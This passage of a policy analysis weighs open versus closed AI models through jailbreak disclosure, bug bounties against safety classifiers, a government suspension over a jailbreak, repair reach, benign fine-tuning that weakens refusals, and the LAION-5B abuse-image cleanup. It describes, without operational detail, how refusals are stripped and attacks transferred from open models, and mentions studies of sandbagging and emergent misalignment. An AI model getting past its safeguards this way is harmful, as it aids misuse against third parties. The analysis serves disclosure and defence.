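The best-known dual-use finding is about refusals. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen open chat models and found that whether a model refused a harmful request depended largely on a single direction in its activations. This explained why refusal training is so fragile, and other researchers used it to design training that makes refusals harder to disable. It also gave people a cheaper way to remove refusals from open models, and many have since published models altered this way.

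It is hard to say how much harm this added. People could already remove safeguards from open models by fine-tuning them, so the new knowledge mostly saved them effort. The defensive benefit is also limited, because a developer can apply stronger training to its next model but not to copies that people have already downloaded.

The research on personas raises the same concern, because a feature that can suppress misalignment can also cause it. Publishing such features is less risky for a closed model, since customers can't edit its activations. With an open model, verifying a finding requires the same access as misusing it.

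### From small open models to the strongest closed ones

No one seems to have measured how much safety research depends on open weights. Casper and colleagues observe in their 2024 paper on audits that most academic evaluation historically used models with openly available parameters, data and methods. Their 2026 paper on open-weight risk adds that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

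The auditing studies show roughly how much this research depends on open models. *AuditBench*, *Pando*, the sandbagging game and the work on secret loyalties all used Llama, Qwen or Gemma models. Several *AuditBench* researchers work at Anthropic and have access to stronger models, but they needed an open one to be able to publish the altered versions for others to test. Hosted fine-tuning can replace open weights for some purposes. Researchers used it to discover emergent misalignment and to run most of the tests of possible fixes.

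Some of the findings are more likely than others to apply to the strongest closed models. Emergent misalignment occurs in both GPT-4o and open models, with similar features behind it, so that explanation probably applies to language models more generally. The auditing game gives less reason to expect this, because a technique that worked on Anthropic's original model failed on the Llama copy. Differences in how the two teams trained their models could explain the failure as easily as differences between the underlying models.

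A model's size may matter more to this research than whether the model is open or closed. Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, a small fraction of Kimi K3's size. Few universities can afford the hardware to study K3 from the inside, and a sparse autoencoder trained for Llama does not work on it.

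## Disclosing jailbreaks: who learns of them and who fixes them

A description of a working jailbreak also tells people how to misuse the model, unlike a finding of bias. Whoever finds a jailbreak therefore has to decide whom to tell and when, and that decision can affect the amount of misuse as much as fixing the jailbreak does.

### The finder's options

When someone reports a jailbreak privately, only the developer learns of it, apart from any attackers who have found it themselves, and the developer can ignore the report. In coordinated disclosure, the finder also tells the developer privately but sets a date for the finding to become public. Immediate publication warns other developers and embarrasses the responsible one into acting quickly, but attackers can use the jailbreak before anyone has fixed it.

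Whether publishing a jailbreak reduces misuse depends on how quickly the developer would otherwise fix it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten attackers already know a jailbreak and publishing it would bring in another 1,000. The developer would need 14 days to fix it after a private report, but only three in a public emergency. If each attacker with a working jailbreak adds one unit of misuse per day, a private report leads to 140 units and immediate publication to 3,030. Publication does less harm only if the developer would otherwise leave the jailbreak unfixed for more than 303 days. A private report with a 90-day deadline also leads to 140 units if the developer finishes in 14 days, but to 3,930 if the developer starts work only after the deadline passes and the jailbreak is published. As in Arora, Telang and Xu's model of software patches, a deadline is useful mainly because the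 threat of publication pushes the developer to act sooner.

These sums assume that a repair ends the misuse, which is roughly true of a hosted model.

### Why finders may not report

Private reporting works only if the company has a way to receive reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them. Ten mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, and nine of those accepted reports of it. The paper suggests that companies take extraction seriously because it threatens their intellectual property.

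Some companies that refused AI reports said that the behaviour was expected, couldn't be reproduced consistently, or had no measurable effect on security. Google said in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. But the victims of a jailbreak are mostly people outside the conversation, such as the targets of a fraud. The point about sessions makes more sense in ordinary software security, where the usual worry is that one user will get at another user's data.

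The count of three in eleven probably understates how receptive companies are. Google excludes jailbreaks from its main programme but has a separate channel for reports of abuse, and only 8% of the companies that provide models had no reporting channel. The study covers written policies, so it can't show how many jailbreaks people found and kept to themselves.

Direct testimony about unreported flaws is thin. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor et al. (2024) drew on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Researchers feared that companies would suspend their accounts or sue them, because leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of this testing. Some had already lost accounts without warning. According to Longpre et al., researchers who were unsure of the rules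 sometimes delayed publication, told only a few close contacts, or chose less sensitive subjects. Nobody has counted how often this happens, and people who have had trouble with companies may be more likely to join such a discussion.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. A technical safe harbour protects these testers' accounts from suspension. The technical one is harder to provide, because an honest tester and an attacker may send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or nonprofit organisations decide which testers to trust, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

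More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection in March 2024, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can choose to adopt. Under HackerOne's definition, it protects researchers only from legal action by the organisation that adopts it, so they could still worry about prosecution. The US Justice Department has a policy against charging good-faith security researchers, but CyberScoop reports that HackerOne had pressed the department for further guidance on how the policy applies to AI systems.

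Some companies already offer protection. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of the others. The policies that mentioned AI were also about twice as likely to commit the company to a response time.

### Attacks that carry over from open models

A jailbreak may work on several companies' models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used small open models to compute attacks, then tried them on closed models. The attacks got most of the test requests past GPT-3.5 but only about 2% past Claude 2. The researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the attacks shortly before publishing. Those companies could block the published examples, but anyone with an open model could compute more.

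Releasing a model's weights can increase the misuse of closed models, and fixing the open model does not reduce that misuse. But the closed models' developers also learned from people who needed no permission to do the work about a weakness that the developers' own testers had not made public.

Disclosing a jailbreak is complicated because the finder may have to warn several companies while keeping the attack secret from everyone else. Software security has long had this problem. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares a set of flaws disclosed in October 2026 with the fault that Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system in 2008, which many vendors had to work together to patch. She expects many more such cases because people using AI tools are examining the same widely shared code. Piao and colleagues mention proposals to standardise reports of AI flaws and relay them along the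 supply chain, so that companies building on someone else's model would also learn of the flaws.

Developers responded to jailbreaks partly with better refusal training and partly with external filters. Anthropic's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a conversation and block it when they detect a prohibited subject. They make attacks computed on an open model less useful, because an attack that works against the refusals a model learns in training must now also get past a classifier that the attacker has not been able to download.

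### What organised testing has found

The largest well-documented test of these classifiers was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic and HackerOne received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took part. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers chose questions whose answers would not themselves be dangerous. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each.

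Nobody succeeded, but the early version of the classifiers they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic put a version that refused fewer harmless requests online for a week as a public challenge. Four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible because the second version was less restrictive and more people could try it.

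Hours of testing are an imperfect measure of effort. Anthropic had to estimate them from surveys in the first bounty, and participants reported their own development time in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests a successor that needs less compute. The later study also excluded users who had no more than 5% of their queries blocked by the classifiers, since some people may have joined to get free use of the model. Both studies used strict criteria for success, so they provide little evidence of how many narrower jailbreaks participants found along the way.

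Government institutes have also tested models, with more success at breaking them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that they were getting harder to find. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. That is a large improvement in a developer's defences, but an attacker can still spend seven hours looking for a jailbreak.

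Figures on the speed of repairs are rarer. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that it had fixed two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, within one business day. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found the flaws while testing the product. They let an attacker take over a user's session, and flaws of this kind are usually easier to fix than jailbreaks. A single case that the company chose to announce also can't establish a typical repair time.

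Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and the company's own teams had already attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside tester found a narrower jailbreak within days of the launch.

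### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

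Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly and privately told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

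The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. It then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model.

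The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Officials reportedly thought it could let adversaries use the models to find vulnerabilities, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* (2026). Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed involved a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

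Anthropic spent the following two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's report could check the claim by repeating the comparison on Kimi K2.7 without asking Anthropic.

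Security professionals were among those who objected to the shutdown. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that roughly a hundred of them asked the government to reverse it, arguing that it took a tool away from defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model. They had a reasonable point about who the shutdown hurt. Someone who wanted only what the jailbreak provided could switch to another model, while companies that had begun to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for defence lost the whole model.

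On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a Commerce Department review of national security concerns. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers the requests that the classifier blocks. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

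The new classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work. The five premises leave out this drawback, which may have outweighed the benefit here, since an attacker could get the same help from other models. Anthropic defends such blocking as a safety margin. The classifiers stop many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still doesn't reach the dangerous abilities. Anthropic had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and judged that Amazon's jailbreak fell within it.

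Disclosure worked in the narrow sense that an outsider reported a flaw, the developer repaired it within weeks, and the repair reached every user. But the finder could not control what happened once the report had gone beyond the developer. Other companies that find a jailbreak in a model they depend on may now hesitate to mention it to an official. Governments, however, may reasonably want to hear about serious jailbreaks before a developer has decided how serious they are.

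### A scale for severity

Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the draft that Anthropic published after restoring Fable 5, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four properties:

| Property | What the assessor asks | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other available tools or models can do the same |
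| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it confidential |

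The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor can't lower the result but can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy it is.

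Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021 and affected a widely used logging component. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been serious. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would get level 0, even though the model does exactly the same thing.

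Amazon's jailbreak would presumably get level 0 by the same rule, because every model Anthropic tested could match its results. A shared scale might have made that argument easier to settle in June, but the two sides would still have had to agree on the tests.

The discoverability score rates a jailbreak as more severe if it has been published than if it has been reported in confidence. This makes sense as a forecast of misuse, but it also means that a developer can keep a flaw's score low by persuading the finder to stay quiet. A developer that uses the score to decide what to repair first may then leave confidential reports until last. The finder's main remedy is to set a deadline after which they will publish the jailbreak.

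The scale also measures capability gain against a changing baseline, so it is a poor guide to whether attackers are becoming more dangerous. If someone released an open model that could find every vulnerability Fable 5 can find, jailbreaks that unlocked that ability in Fable 5 would fall to level 0, even though attackers would be better equipped than before.

### When the weights are public

It seems that disclosing a jailbreak can reduce harm from a hosted model, but with an open-weight model it mostly helps developers improve the next version, because they can't update the copies people already have.

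The asymmetry applies to the harms of disclosure as well as the benefits. As with the research on refusals, publishing a jailbreak of an open model mainly saves attackers some effort, but it may do more damage if the attack also works on closed models. Someone who has tested a jailbreak only on an open model therefore has good reason to try it on closed ones, where the rules allow it, before deciding that publication is harmless.

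However, a company that runs an open model for its customers can also defend it by adding its own filters. Meta has offered a free filter, Llama Guard, since 2023, and in 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges content against a policy that the company writes. A bank that uses an open model to answer customers' questions could respond to a newly disclosed jailbreak by changing its filter the same day, without retraining the model or waiting for the developer. Its customers can't remove the filter, because they can reach the model only through the bank's chat window. Disclosure can therefore lower harm in much the same way as it does for a hosted model.

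Filters don't stop people who run private copies of a model in order to misuse it. The claim about open weights is therefore right about determined attackers with their own hardware, but too pessimistic about the many people who use open models through someone else's service. How much disclosure helps depends on how much misuse comes from each group, and there are no good figures on that.

The benefit of disclosing a jailbreak also depends on whether the people who run the filters hear about it. Someone who finds a jailbreak in a closed model can tell the developer in a single private message. An open model may have thousands of operators, and nobody keeps a list of them. The person who found the jailbreak can warn the largest hosting companies in confidence, but can reach all the others only by publishing it, which also informs attackers.

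## Whether a repair reaches the copies in use

The fourth premise of the argument for scrutiny is that repairs reach the copies people use. This happens much more easily with a hosted model than with an open-weight one, if the developer wants to make the repair.

### One change for every user

OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update shows how quickly a repair to a hosted model can reach its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had shown that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

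Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a 29 April message from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that all free users had the earlier version again and paying users would follow. None of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million users had to install anything.

OpenAI was lucky to have a better version of GPT-4o ready. A flaw such as hiring bias may be present in every version of a model, in which case the developer has to devise a repair before delivering it. The GPT-4o case is therefore good evidence only of how fast a developer can deliver a repair it already has.

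### A new version for every operator

With open weights, someone has to train and publish a repaired version. Each operator then has to hear about it, download it, check that it works with their other software, and switch. An operator who has fine-tuned the old version has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one. People who use somebody else's fine-tuned version have to wait for that person to repeat it or do it themselves.

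Casper and colleagues report more than three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, but this isn't a count of new copies in use, since one company's servers may download the same file repeatedly and some people never run what they download. If OpenAI replaced the file with a repaired one, later downloads would include the repair, but existing copies would not change.

Operators may also struggle to tell which version is current. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 57% of major versions and 65% of minor versions on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, were missing from the model owners' own repositories.

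### How long old versions last

Few studies have directly measured how long people keep outdated weights, but there is good evidence about the software that runs them. Ollama is a popular program for running open models on one's own hardware. Xu, Li and colleagues (*Ollama in the Wild*, 2026) scanned the internet daily for a year from February 2025 for Ollama servers that anyone could reach, and recorded which version of the program each server ran and which models it offered.

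The researchers chose five security fixes and followed the servers running older versions. By the end of the year, only 0.43% to 2.90% of these servers, depending on the fix, had upgraded in place. Hundreds of new servers also appeared already running outdated versions. The most common version over the year was 0.1.33, from 2024, which lacks a fix for a flaw that lets attackers run their own code on the server. The share of servers without that fix rose from 7.9% to 9.3%.

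Other fixes spread much more widely than the upgrade rates suggest, because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. The share of servers missing one 2025 fix fell from 55% to 24% in seven months. It doesn't matter for the fourth premise whether operators update their servers or replace them. But a server that disappears from the scan may still be running the old version at another address or behind a firewall.

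These servers are probably worse maintained than most, since a careful operator wouldn't leave one open to the whole internet. The program's version also doesn't show whether the model's weights are current. The scans do show that old models remain in use, or at least on offer. Meta's Llama 3 appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data, and on about 1,400 servers on an average day, although its successors Llama 3.1 and 3.2 were also available.

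A few companies could make a large difference, because ten cloud and hosting providers accounted for 47% of the observations. Xu and colleagues suggest that these providers warn their customers and change the default settings, which would reach many operators who never read security notices.

### Flaws that pass to derivatives

A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning another. It may inherit the original's flaws, and repairing the original doesn't change the derivative. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that when many applications depend on a few base models, one unresolved flaw can make them all fail in related ways.

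*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged. Some were stored in a file format that can run hidden code on the computer that loads them. Despite the public warnings, 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) still appeared in the code of at least one GitHub project. Other people had made 419 derivatives from 136 of them.

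One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 derivatives, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. The makers of the other 20 may not have known about the problem, because the warning appeared on the original model's page. Changing a model's file format is far easier than retraining it and doesn't alter its behaviour, so repairs to behaviour may spread even more slowly.

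The study's totals need some caution because a flagged file may not contain an attack, and a project whose code mentions a model may not run it. The most frequently mentioned model, for example, was one that Hugging Face had made for software tests. Nobody had scanned most of the sentiment model's derivatives, so a count of flagged ones would also miss some that inherited the problem.

Derivatives also inherit weaknesses in behaviour. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that jailbreaks computed on a base model worked better against its fine-tuned versions than jailbreaks computed on unrelated models did. A company that keeps its fine-tuned model private may therefore still be exposed if the base model is public.

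### Harmless training that weakens safeguards

Even an operator who adopts a repaired model can accidentally undo part of the repair by fine-tuning it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safeguards. Screening the training data for harmful content can't prevent this, because the data contains none.

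Training on ordinary material can compromise a model's safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which this happened to a Llama 2 chat model trained on school mathematics problems. Another team found that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) cites a safety loss of up to 25% after training on Alpaca, a widely used collection of general instructions. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that process sound.

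One plausible explanation is that harmless datasets contain only examples of doing what the user asks, so a model trained on them gets more practice at complying and none at refusing. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) examined which characteristics of specialised datasets make models trained on them easier to attack.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. This matters for anyone who adapts a model to a trade or a language, which is one of the main reasons to use open weights. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts doesn't intend to weaken the model's refusals and may never test them afterwards. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can make the same mistake, but the developer can still screen the model's inputs and outputs. The experiments mostly concern refusals, so it is less clear whether harmless fine-tuning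 also undoes other repairs, such as a correction for bias.

### The images in LAION-5B

The best-documented attempt at a repair after release concerns a dataset, LAION-5B. The German nonprofit LAION assembled it in 2022 as a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, with captions. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen disclosed that they had trained on parts of it.

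In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory checked the list for child sexual abuse images. Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes, short fingerprints computed from known images, so researchers can find matches without viewing the images. Thiel combined hash matching with automated searches for similar material and found many hundreds of known abuse images, along with new candidates that outside organisations verified (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). LAION later put the number of working links to confirmed or likely abuse images at 1,008.

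The researchers also reported the web addresses to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the images were already being removed from the web. Since LAION-5B contains only links, removing an image from its website disables the link in every copy of the list at once. In that respect an open dataset can be as easy to repair as a hosted model. But removal doesn't affect images people have already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset possessed abuse images unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to prevent it.

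LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. LAION (2024) complains that it heard of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before the report came out, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. Software security researchers would usually have told LAION first.

The repair took eight months. LAION compared its records with about 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations, and with Thiel's own hashes, and removed 2,236 links, more than half of which were probably dead. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. The comparison could find only images that had already been recorded, so the new version may still contain others.

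LAION also found a safe way for others to repair old copies of its dataset. Along with the links to abuse images, it removed tens of millions of other links that its filters had marked as suspicious. Someone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete every link that is missing. The links to abuse images are a tiny fraction of the deletions, so the comparison doesn't give offenders a usable directory.

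The owners of old copies still had to act. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, describes finding what appeared to be a copy of LAION-5B on Hugging Face, which disabled access after Thorn reported it. Earlier withdrawals give little reason to expect that most copies disappeared. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites a study of three withdrawn image datasets that remained available through file-sharing sites. Months after their withdrawal, researchers had used them in hundreds of published papers.

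### Models trained on the old data

Cleaning a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. When LAION published the cleaned version, Thiel praised the work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

The main example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway released in October 2022. It stayed on Runway's Hugging Face page until late August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report. Runway removed it days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why it was still there. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of models it no longer actively maintained.

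Other platforms still offered the model when Thorn wrote its report that autumn, and offenders were still using its derivatives more than any other models to make abuse images. Thorn doubts that cleaner training data would have prevented most of this unless the hobbyists who later fine-tuned the model had also been careful about their data. So repairing the dataset addressed only part of the problem, and it left existing models unchanged.

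It can be hard even to tell which models were trained on the old data. The Hugging Face page for one part of Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned dataset, lists some models as trained on it that were last updated in October 2023, ten months before the cleaned data existed. The cleaned version seems to have replaced the old one at the same address and kept its list of models. Someone who relied on that page would wrongly conclude that these models were trained on clean data.

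The risk also varies widely between models. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) notes that PLIP, a model for medical images, used 32,000 images from LAION-5B without rigorous filtering, so they may have included abuse images. If the images had been a random sample, the chance of including even one of the 2,236 links would have been about 1%. The chance was probably even smaller because PLIP's developers wanted medical images. Stable Diffusion's developers used a far larger share of the dataset.

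### What outsiders can't check in closed datasets

Thiel could discover this because LAION had published its list. Outsiders can't compare hashes with a dataset that its owner keeps secret. The case therefore makes open data look worse than closed data partly because outsiders could inspect only the open data.

Amazon's experience suggests that closed collections have similar problems. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that in 2025 Amazon found hundreds of thousands of items of suspected abuse material in its training data. Amazon removed them before training its models. This was a better repair than LAION could make, because no model learned from the items and there were no public copies to recall.

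Child-safety officials said that Amazon hadn't told them where the child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in its training data came from, which could make it harder to find the perpetrators and protect the victims. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying that it had warned the officials in 2024 that it wouldn't have enough information for them to act on. The links in LAION-5B, by contrast, showed where the images were. Outsiders have no way to find out whether other companies check their data as carefully as Amazon did, or at all.

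### Repairs without the developer

A hosted model can be repaired only if its developer is willing and still in business. Open weights let somebody else make the repair, as Perplexity did when it removed the censorship from DeepSeek's R1. More commonly, a developer loses interest in a model that people still use, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Anyone with a copy can keep repairing it, whereas users of a neglected hosted model can only ask for a repair or switch to another model.

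The ability to change a hosted model for everyone can also do harm. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o as efficiently as it later withdrew it, and the update reached all its intended users within two days. The company hadn't announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its formal tests and a small user trial looked good. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes.

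Someone running their own copy of a model would have received such an update only if they chose to install it. A hospital that has tested one version thoroughly may have good reason to keep using it, since an update that repairs one fault may introduce another. Slow adoption keeps flawed versions in use longer, but it also gives people time to notice a bad update before most have installed it.

Outside repairs face the same slow adoption, and users also have to decide whether to trust the person who made them. A repaired model from a stranger may contain new flaws or a hidden trigger. Few outsiders can afford to repair a very large model.

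### The effect on the risk curve

In the illustrative model, r is the share of discovered flaws that are repaired in the copies people use. Suppose 70% of the flaws outsiders discover are reported and fixed. Then r is 0.7 times the repair's reach, which is the share of use the repair covers. The reach figures in the table come from cases in this section. All other values are the same as before, including 100 units of harm before any outsider has access.

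| Source of the reach figure | Reach | r | Outsiders at the lowest point | Lowest total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring GPT-4o | 100% | 0.70 | about 195 | 59 |
| Ollama servers over seven months, including replacements | 57% | 0.40 | about 140 | 84 |
| The sentiment model's derivatives | 17% | 0.117 | about 15 | just under 100 |
| Ollama servers upgraded in place, at best | 3% | 0.02 | 0 | 100 |

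Only the GPT-4o figure measures a repair to a model's behaviour. The others concern server software and file formats, so the table shows how much the curve changes with reach, but not what reach a typical open model achieves. With these numbers, access reduces harm only if repairs reach more than about 14% of use. Below that, harm rises with the first outsider and keeps rising as more are added.

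The comparison favors open weights because it uses the same misuse per outsider in every row. If open weights doubled misuse per outsider, repairs would have to reach about 29% of use before access reduced harm overall.

If the developer refuses to make repairs, however, r falls to zero for a hosted model, and outsiders who find flaws in it can't reduce the harm directly. For an open model, r may hardly change if an outsider can make the repair and users adopt it as readily as they would one from the developer.

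Reach should also count how much people use each copy and how much harm it does. A server that nobody queries has little effect on the total, while one hiring company with an old model may reject thousands of applicants. The value of r also changes over time. The Ollama servers took seven months to reach 57%, and the later improvement doesn't help people who were harmed in the meantime.

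## Sexual deepfakes and biological weapons: harms that grow with access

Repairs can reduce harm only when the harm comes from a malfunction. When a pupil uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, the generator is doing what the pupil wants. An auditor can establish that it can make such pictures, but the pupil has no interest in a corrected version. The same would be true of a language model that helped someone build a biological weapon.

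The illustrative model of total harm then has no term that falls as outsiders find flaws. It has only the misuse term mn, where n is the number of people with access and m is the harm each adds on average. Harm may rise quickly or slowly as access grows, and it may level off if newcomers could have done the same damage with other tools, but extra inspectors don't reduce it. Sexual deepfakes are already common enough to study directly, while nearly all the evidence on biological weapons comes from tests.

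### Image models made to depict real people

Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open-weight image generators, cannot reliably depict a private individual, but anyone can fine-tune them to do so with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It can take as few as 20 photographs of the person, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The maker can then share the added weights, and other people can use them without training anything.

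Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that by the end of 2024 Civitai, a website for sharing image models, offered 34,439 model variants tagged "celebrity". People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. The researchers also reviewed 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, on Civitai and Hugging Face, and judged that 2,083 were meant to depict an identifiable person, who was a woman in 96% of cases. The tag "celebrity" is applied loosely, since one of the women had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

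These figures don't measure how many sexual images people made. One download can produce thousands of pictures or none, and nobody can count the images made on private computers. Only 14.5% of the celebrity variants had the tag "sexy", and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide the purpose of their variants, and 14 of the 100 most popular variants depicted performers in adult films. Bengio and colleagues say that the creation of intimate images without consent is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited.

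All the celebrity variants came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. The variants were downloaded an average of more than 5,000 times per uploader. A few people who can fine-tune a model can enable many others to misuse one, so an estimate of misuse that considers only technically able users would be far too low.

The release of Flux in August 2024 also provides a rough test of marginal risk, because people could already make deepfakes with Stable Diffusion. Uploads of celebrity variants jumped that month, and by December 44% of the LoRA variants of Flux that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai depicted real people. They attribute the jump to better pictures and cheaper customisation. The timing can't prove this, because uploads had already been rising, but it counts against assuming that a release is harmless whenever something similar is already available.

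### Abuse images, and what closed services prevent

According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Cleaning the LAION-5B dataset did not change these generators.

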